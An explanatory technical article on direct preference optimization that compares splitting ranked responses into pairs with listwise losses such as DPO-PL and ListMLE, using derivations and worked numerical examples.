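# Pairwise and listwise preference optimization: what DPO loses when it splits ranked responses into pairs

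## What is direct preference optimization, and why does it use pairs?

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between responses. Each training example contains a prompt and two responses, one that a judge preferred and one that the judge rejected. Training raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler way to do what developers had previously done with reinforcement learning.

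The judgments often cover more than two responses at once. A rater may have ranked nine responses, or a scoring model may have graded four, before a developer split the list into pairs and trained on them as if they were unrelated. Whether splitting the list loses anything important depends on how DPO uses each pair.

### Probabilities, preferences and the reference model

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability that depends on the prompt and the text so far. The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 make a response with probability 0.01. In practice, developers add the logarithms of the probabilities instead of multiplying the probabilities themselves. For example, in *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report*, Liu,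 Kawahara and colleagues (2026) compute the DPO loss for the Japanese model family LLM-jp-4 from the sum of token log-probabilities over the entire response, with no correction for length.

A model fresh from pre-training reproduces what is common in its training text, which is not always what people want. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A model should be able to recognize the misconception, but should not assert it in half of its answers. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate demonstrations, fixes part of this. But demonstrations take a lot of work to write, and it is often easier to pick the better of two responses. Many tasks also have no single right response to copy, which *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) gives as its reason for using preference training on open-ended writing.

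The standard way to use such judgments was reinforcement learning from human feedback. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe the version behind OpenAI's InstructGPT in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts, then trained a reward model to predict human rankings of model outputs for 33,000 prompts. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to make the language model produce responses with high predicted reward. Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's outputs to GPT-3's about 85% of the time. However, this method requires training several models and repeatedly sampling from one of them in the process. DPO has the same aim but needs neither a separate reward model nor this sampling.

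Both methods need a reference model, a fixed copy of the model that training starts from, against which they measure change. This is usually the model produced by supervised fine-tuning. Where none exists, Rafailov and colleagues make one by fine-tuning on the preferred responses alone. The reference model is used to limit how much the trained model changes, because a learned reward is accurate only on text similar to what the raters judged, and an unconstrained language model may move away from such text or produce only a few high-scoring answers. The reference model also provides a baseline for scoring responses. Long responses have tiny probabilities whatever their quality, so raw probability is a poor score. Dividing the trained model's probability by the reference model's removes much of this effect.

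### From a reward to a loss on pairs

Suppose every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a reward $r(x,y)$, a number that no one observes directly but that governs people's choices. Call the exponential of the reward the response's weight, $w$. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, then gives the probability that one response beats another as its share of their two weights:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \frac{w_1}{w_1 + w_2} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2),$$

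where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. Take three responses A, B and C with weights 4, 2 and 1. A beats B with probability 4/6, or 67%, A beats C with probability 80%, and B beats C with probability 67%. Only the ratios of the weights matter, so adding the same constant to all three rewards changes nothing. The whole derivation of DPO turns on that fact.

It begins with the goal that reinforcement learning from human feedback already had. For each prompt, find the model $\pi$ that earns a high average reward without moving far from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

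$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

The second average is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, which measures how far apart their probability distributions are, and $\beta$ is the penalty per unit of divergence.

The second step is to solve this. Putting both terms under one average and dividing by $-\beta$ turns the problem into minimizing the average of $\log \pi(y\mid x)$ minus the log of $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. That last quantity does not sum to one over all responses, but dividing it by its total, $Z(x)$, makes it a proper distribution. What remains is the KL divergence between $\pi$ and this new distribution, plus a constant that $\pi$ cannot affect. A KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two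 distributions coincide, so the best model is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}.$$

Suppose $\beta = 1$, A, B and C are the only possible responses, and the reference model gives each of them probability 1/3. Then $Z = (4+2+1)/3 = 7/3$, and the best model gives them probabilities 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. With a real language model, $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, which takes far too much computation to estimate, so the formula is of little direct use.

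Rafailov and colleagues' third step is to read it backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging expresses the reward through the model that is best for it:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

The first term is the implicit reward, $s$. The second is intractable, but it depends only on the prompt. In the example, A's implicit reward is $\log(12/7)$, or 0.54, and $\log Z$ is 0.85. Their sum is 1.39, or $\log 4$, which is A's original reward.

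Finally, put this expression into the Bradley-Terry model. Both responses answer the same prompt, both rewards contain the same $\beta\log Z(x)$, and the subtraction removes it. For A and B the difference in implicit rewards is $\log(12/7) - \log(6/7) = \log 2$, and $\sigma(\log 2)$ is 2/3, exactly the probability that the original weights gave. So the reward model is no longer necessary. Write $s_w$ and $s_l$ for the implicit rewards that the model in training gives to the preferred and the rejected response, and choose the model that makes the observed preferences most probable:

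$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(s_w - s_l)\big].$$

At the start of training, the model equals its reference, so every implicit reward is zero and each pair contributes a loss of $\log 2$, about 0.69. When the preferred response's reward leads by $\log 2$, the loss falls to 0.41. The updates also shrink, because the gradient is scaled by $\sigma(s_l - s_w)$ as well as $\beta$. This multiplier is 1/2 at the start, 1/3 when the preferred response leads by $\log 2$, and 2/3 when it trails by the same margin. Rafailov and colleagues found that removing the multiplier could cause the model to degenerate. Because the loss depends only on the difference between the two rewards, it can decrease even when both responses become less probable, as long as the rejected response's probability falls faster relative to the reference.

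DPO does not have to use pairs. The prompt term cancels when at least two responses are compared, and it also cancels from the probability of a whole ranking under the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to longer lists. Rafailov and colleagues derived that version in an appendix but ran no experiments on it, as *LiPO* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2024) points out. They probably used pairs because the available data came in pairs. One of the main datasets in their experiments was a collection of 170,000 dialogues from the AI company Anthropic, each ending in two responses and a label for the better one. DPO did well on this kind of data and was much easier to run than PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm. On summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 as judge preferred DPO's output to the human-written summary about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO.

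### Where the rankings come from

Many preference datasets start with more than two responses per prompt. Liu, Qin and colleagues give two reasons for this. A human rater who has already read a long prompt can judge several responses with little more effort than judging two, and sampling several responses from the same prompt is computationally efficient.

InstructGPT is the best-known case of human ranking. Ouyang and colleagues showed labelers between four and nine responses at once to collect comparisons faster. A ranking of four contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, all of which went into training the reward model. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar public project, in which more than 13,500 volunteers built a dataset, partly by ranking two or more replies to the same message. Several volunteers could rank the same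 replies, and their orders could conflict, so the project merged them with a variant of Tideman's method, a voting rule that builds one order from head-to-head majorities. Each reply's rank comes from the merged order, so a narrow majority and a unanimous verdict can look the same in the data.

In other datasets, a model judges the responses. For *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) collected 63,967 prompts and had four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, respond to each. GPT-4 then scored every response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. The researchers had it score all four responses to a prompt together to keep its standards consistent. They count 340,025 pairs, or 5.3 per prompt out of a possible six; tied scores presumably account for the rest. A user who downloads only "chosen" and "rejected" columns made from these sets of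 four scored responses gets much less information.

The third source is the model being trained. A developer samples several responses to each prompt, ranks them by their reward model scores, and can then choose which ones to pair in many ways. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) picked seven responses per prompt at set points in the score distribution (the minimum, the maximum, the mean, and one and two standard deviations either side of the mean) and trained a separate DPO model on each of the 21 possible pairings of those points.

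### Three ways to cut a list into pairs

Suppose a judge gives responses A, B, C and D the scores 9, 7, 6 and 3. Developers commonly make pairs from such a list in three ways, and *Permutative Preference Alignment from Listwise Ranking of Human Judgments* (2024) implements all three as variants of DPO.

| Method | Pairs from A, B, C, D | Pairs from a list of K |
|---|---|---|
| Best-versus-worst | A over D | 1 |
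| Best-versus-rest | A over B, A over C, A over D | K − 1 |
| All pairs | A over B, A over C, A over D, B over C, B over D, C over D | K(K − 1)/2 |

Best-versus-worst gives the clearest contrast and the least noise per pair, since a judge is unlikely to have confused a 9 with a 3. But B and C never enter training at all. Best-versus-rest brings them in, though only as losers. B is the second-best response in the list, and every update that involves it lowers its probability relative to A's. With all pairs, B wins twice and loses once, C wins once and loses twice, and the training signal reflects where each of them stands. The usual loss for all-pairs DPO is the ordinary DPO loss averaged over the six pairs:

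$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{all pairs}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\sum_{i \text{ above } j}\log\sigma(s_i - s_j)\right].$$

Liu, Qin and colleagues write the same thing as a sum instead of an average.

*Multi-Preference Optimization* (2024) says that datasets with more than two responses per prompt are commonly converted to pairs, and uses all-pairs DPO as one of its baselines. For human labels, *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) says the usual practice is to generate a few responses and label either a single pair or every pair. It proposes generating a larger pool of responses and using a fixed labeling budget on the most informative pairs.

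### Pairwise DPO in 2026

Technical reports from 2026 show that pairwise DPO is still in ordinary use, with pairs from quite different sources. LLM-jp-4, which appeared in October, is a typical example of best-versus-worst pairing. Liu, Kawahara and colleagues sampled four responses per prompt from the fine-tuned model, had the open model gpt-oss-120b score them for helpfulness from 1 to 10, and kept the highest and the lowest. They kept a helpfulness pair only if the top score was above 6 and the gap was at least 2, and they dropped pairs in which one response was more than one and a half times as long as the other. The list above would pass the score filter and yield the pair A over D. A list with scores of 9, 9, 8 and 8 would yield no pair, because the gap is only 1. The size of the gap affects only whether a pair is kept, so a gap of 2 and a gap of 6 count the same in training.

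*Index SLM Technical Report*, from July, describes a similar method for writing tasks, in which an in-house reward model scores sampled responses and the scores are used to form pairs. Together with manually annotated pairs for instruction-following and a separate set for safety, these made a total of over 100,000 pairs.

Other developers build pairs directly. *Jais 2* (2026) reports training an Arabic-centered model with DPO on more than 200,000 pairs, with $\beta = 0.1$. For some of those pairs, the model wrote a response, and a stronger model criticized it and supplied a better one. The open models OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 also have a DPO stage, according to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026). For 125,000 of OLMo 3's pairs, a 32-billion-parameter model wrote the preferred response and a 0.6-billion-parameter model wrote the rejected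 one, on the assumption that the larger model's answer is better. Pairs like these never came from a ranking, so no ranking information was lost in making them. The question of what pairs lose applies to pipelines like LLM-jp-4's and datasets like *UltraFeedback*.

### The complaint against pairs

Liu, Qin and colleagues argue against pairs in section 2.5 of *LiPO*, where they review earlier methods. They write that all pairwise approaches "ignore listwise permutation information beyond pairs", and that considering all the candidates for a prompt together "may allow the policy to learn more effectively". The claim is cautious and also vague, since the section gives no example of information that a ranking contains and its pairs lack.

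Their second objection is that a method that uses only the order of the responses ignores how far apart their scores are. Such a method treats scores of 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 the same as scores of 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49, although the differences are large in the first list and tiny in the second. It also has to put tied responses in some order. Liu, Qin and colleagues criticize DPO-PL, the version of DPO that fits the whole ranking with the Plackett-Luce model, on the same grounds, so the objection isn't specific to pairs.

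"Pairs lose information" can mean at least four things. First, best-versus-worst and best-versus-rest discard pairs, which can be fixed by keeping them. Second, all-pairs DPO keeps every pair but ignores the dependence between them, treating the six pairs from one ranking of four responses as six independent judgments. Third, when several raters rank the same list differently, pairs can hide how their opinions were divided. Fourth, training that uses only the order loses the gaps between scores. *LiPO*'s first objection could refer to any of the first three. It is harder to defend against all-pairs DPO than it looks, because the six pairs from a single ranking of four responses completely determine the order.

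## What does a ranking say that its separate pairs do not?

Counting wins in the six pairs from a ranking of A, B, C and D recovers its order: A has three wins, B has two, C has one and D has none. This works for a list of any length, so all-pairs DPO discards no data. It ignores only that the six outcomes came from the same ranking and therefore had to be consistent.

In statistics, splitting a ranking into pairs is called rank breaking, as in *Learning from Comparisons and Choices* (2017). Han and Xu (2023) describe the result as "a loss of dependence" among the pairs from one ranking in *A Unified Analysis of Likelihood-Based Estimators in the Plackett-Luce Model*.

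### Why most sets of pair outcomes match no ranking

A list of K responses has K! possible rankings and K(K − 1)/2 pairs. If each pair could go either way regardless of the others, there would be $2^{K(K-1)/2}$ possible sets of outcomes, a number that grows much faster with K than the number of rankings.

| List size | Pairs | Possible rankings | Possible sets of pair outcomes | Share of sets that match a ranking |
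|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 8 | 75% |
| 4 | 6 | 24 | 64 | 37.5% |
| 9 | 36 | 362,880 | about 69 billion | about 1 in 189,000 |

InstructGPT's labelers ranked up to nine responses at once. Identifying one ranking of nine responses takes about 18.5 bits, or yes-or-no answers, while recording the outcomes of their 36 pairs would take 36 bits if those outcomes were unrelated.

Every set that matches no ranking contains a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. Cattelan (2012) calls these circular triads in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*. With three responses, two of the eight sets are cycles. With four, 40 of the 64 contain at least one. Csiszár (2007) points out in *Conditional independence relations and log-linear models for random permutations* that a set with no cycle matches exactly one ranking.

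A judge who compares responses in separate pairs can produce a cycle, which is impossible in a ranking. Cattelan's running example is a survey of 303 students in Vienna, who compared six foreign universities two at a time. A student could choose London over Paris and Paris over Milan, then choose Milan over London. This might be carelessness, and Cattelan mentions a study of aircraft wiring that used the consistency of experts' answers to check their reliability. It might also be a real preference, if the student had a different quality in mind for each comparison. A ranking would not show the cycle in either case, so in this respect separate pair judgments can contain more information.

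Some rankings are built from pairwise comparisons. In the main experiments in *LiPO*, Liu, Qin and colleagues used a reward model to compare every pair among eight responses, then scored each response by its average probability of winning. Averaging would have hidden any cycle in the reward model's preferences.

DPO's loss is the same whether a rater judged the pairs one at a time or a developer extracted them from a ranking. Pairs from a ranking cannot form a cycle (A over B, B over C, C over A), but pairs judged one at a time can, and a model of such data should allow for it.

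### What treating the pairs as independent does

The Bradley-Terry model gives every response a single weight, which rules out cycles in the probabilities but not in individual outcomes. If A is more likely than not to beat B, and B is more likely than not to beat C, then the probability that A beats C must be at least as high as either of those probabilities. *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026) gives rock-paper-scissors as a case that the model cannot represent for this reason. *A Bayesian Mallows approach to non-transitive pair comparison data* (2017) notes that data generated from the model often contain cycles, particularly when the items are close in strength.

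For example, if responses A, B and C have weights 4, 2 and 1, A beats B with probability 2/3, A beats C with probability 4/5, and B beats C with probability 2/3. If the three outcomes are independent, the probability of any combination is the product of its three pair probabilities.

| Combination | A against B × A against C × B against C | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 2/3 × 4/5 × 2/3 | 0.356 |
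| A, C, B | 2/3 × 4/5 × 1/3 | 0.178 |
| B, A, C | 1/3 × 4/5 × 2/3 | 0.178 |
| B, C, A | 1/3 × 1/5 × 2/3 | 0.044 |
| C, A, B | 2/3 × 1/5 × 1/3 | 0.044 |
| C, B, A | 1/3 × 1/5 × 1/3 | 0.022 |
| Cycle: A over B, B over C, C over A | 2/3 × 1/5 × 2/3 | 0.089 |
| Cycle: B over A, A over C, C over B | 1/3 × 4/5 × 1/3 | 0.089 |

The six rankings have a total probability of 0.822. The remaining 0.178 belongs to two cycles that no ranking can contain. With weights of 100, 10 and 1, the cycles' share falls to 1.6%. With equal weights, it rises to 25%. DPO starts with equal weights because every implicit reward is zero before the first update. For a list of four, combinations with cycles start with 62.5% of the probability.

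In the order A, B, C, once A has beaten B and B has beaten C, A is certain to beat C, so this third pair should add nothing to the loss. All-pairs DPO still adds $-\ln(4/5) = \ln(5/4)$, or 0.22, for it, which is more than a fifth of the total of 1.03 (before averaging over the three pairs). It also keeps raising A's reward and lowering C's because of this pair, with a multiplier of 1/5.

Deleting the third pair would not fix the calculation, because the first two outcomes also affect each other. Suppose all six rankings are equally likely. A beats B in half of them: A, B, C; A, C, B; and C, A, B. B beats C in only one of those three. The correct probability of the order A, B, C is therefore

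$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{1}{3} \times 1 = \tfrac{1}{6},$$

while independent pairs give 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2, or 1/8. Learning that A beat B makes it less likely that B is a strong response, and the pairwise loss takes no account of this.

One way to remove the cycles is to discard them and rescale the remaining probabilities. Csiszár describes such a model, due to Babington Smith, in which a judge makes every comparison independently and the result counts only if it contains no cycle. With Bradley-Terry probabilities for the pairs, this becomes the Mallows-Bradley-Terry model. It raises the probability of A, B, C from 0.356 to 0.356/0.822, or 0.432. It also changes the pair probabilities, because the discarded cycles contained a disproportionate number of upsets. A now beats B 70% of the time instead of 67%, and beats C 86% of the time instead of 80%. The Plackett-Luce model also excludes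 cycles but keeps the original pair probabilities, and it gives the same ranking a probability of 0.381.

### Four meanings of "lost information"

The cycles concern only one of the four losses listed in the previous section. The other three have different causes, and fitting the whole ranking would not fix all of them.

**Discarded pairs.** Four responses can be ordered in 24 ways. Knowing only that A beats D leaves 12 possible orders, knowing that A beats each of the others leaves six, and knowing all six pairs leaves one. Selecting pairs by their position in the ranking can also distort the pairs that remain. *Statistical Inference for Incomplete Ranking Data* (Ahmadi Fahandar, Hüllermeier and Couso, 2017) works through a case in which many rankings of three items follow the Plackett-Luce model with weights 14, 5 and 1, and the dataset keeps only the top two items from each ranking. The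 last column below extends the paper's calculation to best-versus-worst pairs.

| How often the stronger response wins | All pairs kept | Only the top two kept | Only the best and worst kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight 14 against 5 | 74% | 71% | 88% |
| Weight 14 against 1 | 93% | 76% | 98% |
| Weight 5 against 1 | 83% | 56% | 86% |

The weakest response reaches the top two only in rankings where it did unusually well, so a dataset of top-two pairs makes it look better than it is. Best-versus-worst pairing makes it look worse, because it keeps a pair only when the third response falls between the two, and upsets are rarer between responses that far apart. The odds of the strongest response beating the weakest rise from 14 to 1 to about 44 to 1, so DPO would learn a larger reward gap than the judges' choices support. This assumes that repeated rankings vary as the Plackett-Luce model describes.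 If a scoring model always returned the same order, there would be no upsets to lose. Ahmadi Fahandar and colleagues also show that picking one pair at random from each ranking causes no distortion, so the distortion comes from selecting pairs by rank and not simply from keeping fewer of them.

When each list has one ranking and no scores, the only loss in all-pairs DPO is that it ignores the dependence between pairs. Hajek, Oh and Xu (2014), in *Minimax-optimal Inference from Partial Rankings*, show that under the Plackett-Luce model two pairs from the same ranking are independent if they have no response in common. A against B and C against D meet this condition, but A against B and A against C do not. A ranking of nine responses therefore yields at most four independent pairs at a time, out of 36. A developer could train on just those four, but that would discard the other 32. To fit all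 36, in Hajek and colleagues' words, "we pretend" they are independent.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the InstructGPT paper, reports that comparisons from the same labeling task were "very correlated", and that shuffling all the comparisons into one dataset made the reward model overfit in a single pass. With nine responses to a prompt, each response could appear in eight separate updates. Putting every pair from a prompt into the same update fixed the overfitting and considerably improved accuracy on held-out comparisons. It also meant running the model once per response instead of once per pair. But the loss was still an average over pairs, with no term for the dependence between them. The overfitting came from how the developers scheduled the data, and it is not evidence that a reward model needs a list-based loss.

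There is also reason to expect sensible rewards from the pairwise fit, despite its false assumption that the pairs are independent. Han and Xu show that, given many rankings, the fitted rewards make each response's expected rank equal its average observed rank. A response's rank is one plus the number of responses that beat it. For A, with weight 4, the expected rank is 1 + 1/3 + 1/5, or 1.53. For B it is 2, and for C it is 2.47. These sums are correct even if the outcomes are dependent, because the average of a sum is always the sum of the averages. *Learning from Comparisons and Choices* finds that the pairwise fit performs similarly to the full-ranking fit when the rankings are complete, but warns that rank breaking can go wrong with partial ones.

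**Differences between populations.** Suppose a thousand people rank the same four responses, and a developer pools their pairs without recording who made which ranking. The shares of people who chose each of the 24 possible orders are 23 free numbers, since they must sum to one. There are only six pair frequencies, so populations with different shares can have the same pair frequencies. Counting wins no longer recovers the rankings, because the pooled pairs do not show which outcomes came from the same person. The Bradley-Terry model then reduces the six frequencies to three reward differences, a further simplification that *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* describes as a loss of "expressive power".

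None of this applies to a list with only one ranking. *UltraFeedback* uses GPT-4 as its only judge, so its lists contain no disagreement for the pairs to hide. OpenAssistant's volunteers did disagree, but their rankings were merged before anyone made pairs, so a loss that fits the whole merged ranking can't recover the disagreement either.

Liu, Qin and colleagues' second objection is about the loss of the gaps between responses' scores. The gaps disappear when a developer converts the scores to a ranking, before making any pairs. A dataset of pairs can keep them by storing the score gap alongside each pair, and it then contains more information about the scores than a complete ranking does.

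## How does DPO-PL learn from a whole ranking?

DPO-PL accounts for the dependence between pairs from the same ranking, which all-pairs DPO ignores. Its loss is based on the probability of the whole order under the Plackett-Luce model, which allows no cycles. It also uses every response in the list, while best-versus-worst training discards most pairs. But its only input is the order, so it still can't use the gaps between scores.

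### Ranking as repeated choice

The Plackett-Luce model describes a ranking as a series of choices. A judge picks the best response from the full list, then the best of the rest, and so on until only one remains. Each response has a positive weight, and the probability that it is picked next is its weight divided by the total weight of the responses still in the list. Nagpal notes in *Preference Models assume Proportional Hazards of Utilities* (2025) that Luce and Plackett introduced the model independently, Luce in a 1959 book on individual choice and Plackett in a 1975 article on permutations.

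Take responses A, B and C with weights 4, 2 and 1. The judge picks A first with probability 4/7. That leaves B and C, and the judge picks B with probability 2/3. C is then the only one left, so the order A, B, C has probability

$$\frac{4}{4+2+1}\times\frac{2}{2+1}\times 1 = \frac{8}{21} \approx 0.381.$$

The table gives the same calculation for all six orders, next to the probabilities that independent pairs give.

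| Ranking | First pick × second pick | Plackett-Luce | Independent pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 4/7 × 2/3 | 0.381 | 0.356 |
| A, C, B | 4/7 × 1/3 | 0.190 | 0.178 |
| B, A, C | 2/7 × 4/5 | 0.229 | 0.178 |
| B, C, A | 2/7 × 1/5 | 0.057 | 0.044 |
| C, A, B | 1/7 × 2/3 | 0.095 | 0.044 |
| C, B, A | 1/7 × 1/3 | 0.048 | 0.022 |
| Total | | 1 | 0.822 |

The Plackett-Luce probabilities sum to one, and they give the same pairwise probabilities as the Bradley-Terry model. For example, A finishes above B in three of the orders, and the probabilities of those three add up to 2/3.

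Treating the pairs as independent underestimates the probability of some orders much more than others. Orders that start with A are 7% more likely under Plackett-Luce, while orders that start with C are more than twice as likely. For C to come first, it has to beat both A and B. If these are independent upsets, the probability is 1/5 × 1/3, or 1/15. But a judge who liked C enough to put it above A would probably put it above B too, so the Plackett-Luce probability is higher, at 1/7.

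Treating a ranking as a series of picks requires no assumption about how the judge chooses. *Choice by Elimination via Deep Neural Networks* (2016) explains that the chain rule of probability lets us write any distribution over rankings as the probability of the first pick, times the probability of the second pick given the first, and so on. Luce added the assumption that at each stage the judge picks a response with probability proportional to its weight, and that this weight stays the same whichever other responses are still in the list.

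Nagpal shows that this product matches the formula statisticians use to fit the Cox proportional hazards model, a standard tool in medical statistics for analyzing survival times. In the Cox model, each factor is the probability that one particular patient, out of all those still at risk, is the next to die or relapse.

### From the ranking to the loss

Rafailov and colleagues derive DPO-PL in appendix A.3 of the DPO paper. They start from the result they had already used for pairs, that a response's reward equals its implicit reward $s$ plus a term $\beta \log Z(x)$ that depends only on the prompt. Since a weight is the exponential of a reward, each response's weight is $e^{s}$ multiplied by $Z(x)^\beta$. The first stage of the ranking A, B, C then becomes

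$$\frac{w_A}{w_A+w_B+w_C} = \frac{Z(x)^\beta e^{s_A}}{Z(x)^\beta e^{s_A}+Z(x)^\beta e^{s_B}+Z(x)^\beta e^{s_C}} = \frac{e^{s_A}}{e^{s_A}+e^{s_B}+e^{s_C}}.$$

The unknown factor multiplies every term, so it cancels. The second stage has one fewer response, but the remaining responses still answer the same prompt, so the factor cancels there too. The same happens at every later stage, however long the list is.

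We can check this with the earlier example, in which the best model gives A, B and C probabilities 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. Dividing these by the reference probability of 1/3 gives $e^{s}$ values of 12/7, 6/7 and 3/7, which sum to 3. A's share of the total is 4/7, and B's share of what remains is 2/3. The original weights gave the same probabilities for the two stages.

To get the loss, number the responses by rank, so that response 1 is the judge's favorite and response K comes last. Then take the negative logarithm of the ranking's probability and average it over the data:

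$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO-PL}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\log\frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K}e^{s_j}}\right].$$

The sum can stop at K − 1 because the last stage has only one candidate and adds nothing. *C-3DPO* (Asadi, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes the result as a series of ordinary classification problems. At each stage, the remaining responses are the classes and the judge's pick is the correct label.

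With K = 2 there is only one stage, and dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{s_1}$ gives $1/(1+e^{-(s_1-s_2)}) = \sigma(s_1-s_2)$, the preference probability in ordinary DPO. DPO-PL is therefore the same as DPO on datasets with only one pair per prompt.

For longer lists, *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (Wu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes the DPO-PL loss as "strictly more informative than any single pairwise comparison" from the same list. That is an argument against discarding pairs, but all-pairs DPO keeps every pair, so comparing it with DPO-PL requires a closer look at the two losses.

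### Where the two losses differ

The difference is easiest to see in a list of three. The final stage, B against C, is an ordinary DPO pair and contributes the same amount to both losses. Only the treatment of A differs. Write $a$ for B's weight divided by A's, and $b$ for C's weight divided by A's. DPO-PL contributes

$$-\log\frac{w_A}{w_A+w_B+w_C} = \log(1+a+b),$$

while the pairs A over B and A over C contribute

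$$\log(1+a)+\log(1+b) = \log(1+a+b+ab).$$

The extra term $ab$ comes from treating the two wins as independent. In longer lists, every stage except the last has extra terms like this, so the summed all-pairs loss is always higher than the DPO-PL loss.

The extra term, and so the dependence between pairs, matters most for rankings that the model does not yet predict well, and hardly at all for those it has already learned. When the model strongly agrees with the judge, with weights of 100, 10 and 1, the two quantities inside the logarithms are 1.11 and 1.111. With equal weights, as at the start of training, they are 3 and 4. If the model has the order backwards, with implicit rewards of 0, 1 and 2 for the judge's first, second and third choices, they are 11.1 and 31.2.

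### ListMLE and PRO

The loss predates DPO and comes from learning to rank, the branch of machine learning that orders search results. Xia, Liu and colleagues (2008) introduced it as ListMLE ("MLE" stands for maximum likelihood estimation) in *Listwise Approach to Learning to Rank*. ListMLE trains a function that scores each document based on its features, maximizing the Plackett-Luce probability of the correct order. DPO-PL does the same with responses, using implicit rewards as the scores. *Permutative Preference Alignment from Listwise Ranking of Human Judgments* calls the two methods equivalent.

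Xia and colleagues chose this loss for its mathematical properties. As a function of the scores, it is convex and so has no false minima, and the time to compute it grows only in proportion to the length of the list. The loss in an earlier method, ListNet, averages over every possible permutation, which takes far too long for all but short lists. When the researchers tried ListMLE on artificial lists of 15 points, it put 92% of the test lists in exactly the right order. A simplified ListNet did so for between 77% and 92% of the lists, and a method called RankCosine for between 5% and 92%, depending on how the researchers converted ranks to target scores. ListMLE needs no such conversion. All three methods use whole lists, so this test does not show that lists are better than pairs.

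Another method, Preference Ranking Optimization (PRO), applied the same formula to language models. In *Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment*, Song, Yu and colleagues (2023) started with a loss that compares the best response with all the others at once. Because this loss ignores the order of the others, they repeated the comparison after removing the best response, and again after removing the next best. They noticed only afterwards that the result was close to the Plackett-Luce model.

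Unlike DPO, PRO uses the average log-probability per token under the model being trained as its reward, with no reference model. Three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 have an average log-probability of −1.54. Exponentiating this gives a weight of 0.22, the geometric mean of the three probabilities. A response that the starting model finds likely therefore begins with a high reward, whereas under DPO-PL every response begins with a reward of zero. PRO also adds a term that trains the model to imitate the top response. The term's coefficient rises with the length of the list, from 0.05 for two responses to 0.2 for three. In *LiPO*, Liu and colleagues state that their framework with the ListMLE loss is equivalent to both DPO-PL and PRO. All three use the same formula to turn rewards into a loss, but the LiPO framework uses DPO's implicit reward, so it does not reproduce PRO's training.

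On Anthropic's dialogue data, with only two responses per prompt, Song and colleagues report that a separate reward model scored PRO at 55.4 and DPO at 52.8. A list of two has only one stage, so this advantage must come from PRO's reward, its imitation term or other training settings rather than from fitting a longer ranking.

Song and colleagues also propose a version that uses score gaps, which plain DPO-PL does not. At each stage, it multiplies the reward of each losing response by the difference between the winner's score and that response's score, so that narrow and large losses have different effects.

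### What an update does to each response

The loss is a single number, but training depends on its gradient. Define the push on a response as the negative of the loss's derivative with respect to that response's implicit reward. A positive push raises the reward, and a negative push lowers it. Differentiating one stage at a time gives

$$\text{push}_i = 1-\sum_{k=1}^{i}\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K}e^{s_j}}.$$

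Every response is the judge's pick at exactly one stage, which accounts for the 1. The sum adds up the probabilities that the model gave the response at each stage where it was a candidate. The push is therefore the number of times the judge picked the response minus the number the model expected. The gradient for the model's parameters $\theta$ combines the pushes, each multiplied by the direction that makes that response more probable:

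$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO-PL}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{K}\text{push}_i\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)\right].$$

For pairs, the push is the multiplier from ordinary DPO, $\sigma(s_l-s_w)$, with a plus sign for the winner and a minus sign for the loser. A response in several pairs receives the sum of its pushes. The table gives the pushes on the first, second and third responses in a ranking of three. The implicit rewards are all equal in the left column and are 0, 1 and 2 in the right column, where the model has the order exactly backwards. Wu and colleagues prove that, for any given set of rewards, this reversed order gives the highest DPO-PL loss.

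| Loss | Equal implicit rewards | Implicit rewards 0, 1, 2 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO-PL | 0.667, 0.167, −0.833 | 0.910, 0.486, −1.396 |
| All pairs | 1, 0, −1 | 1.612, 0, −1.612 |
| Best-versus-rest | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1.612, −0.731, −0.881 |
| Best-versus-worst | 0.5, 0, −0.5 | 0.881, 0, −0.881 |

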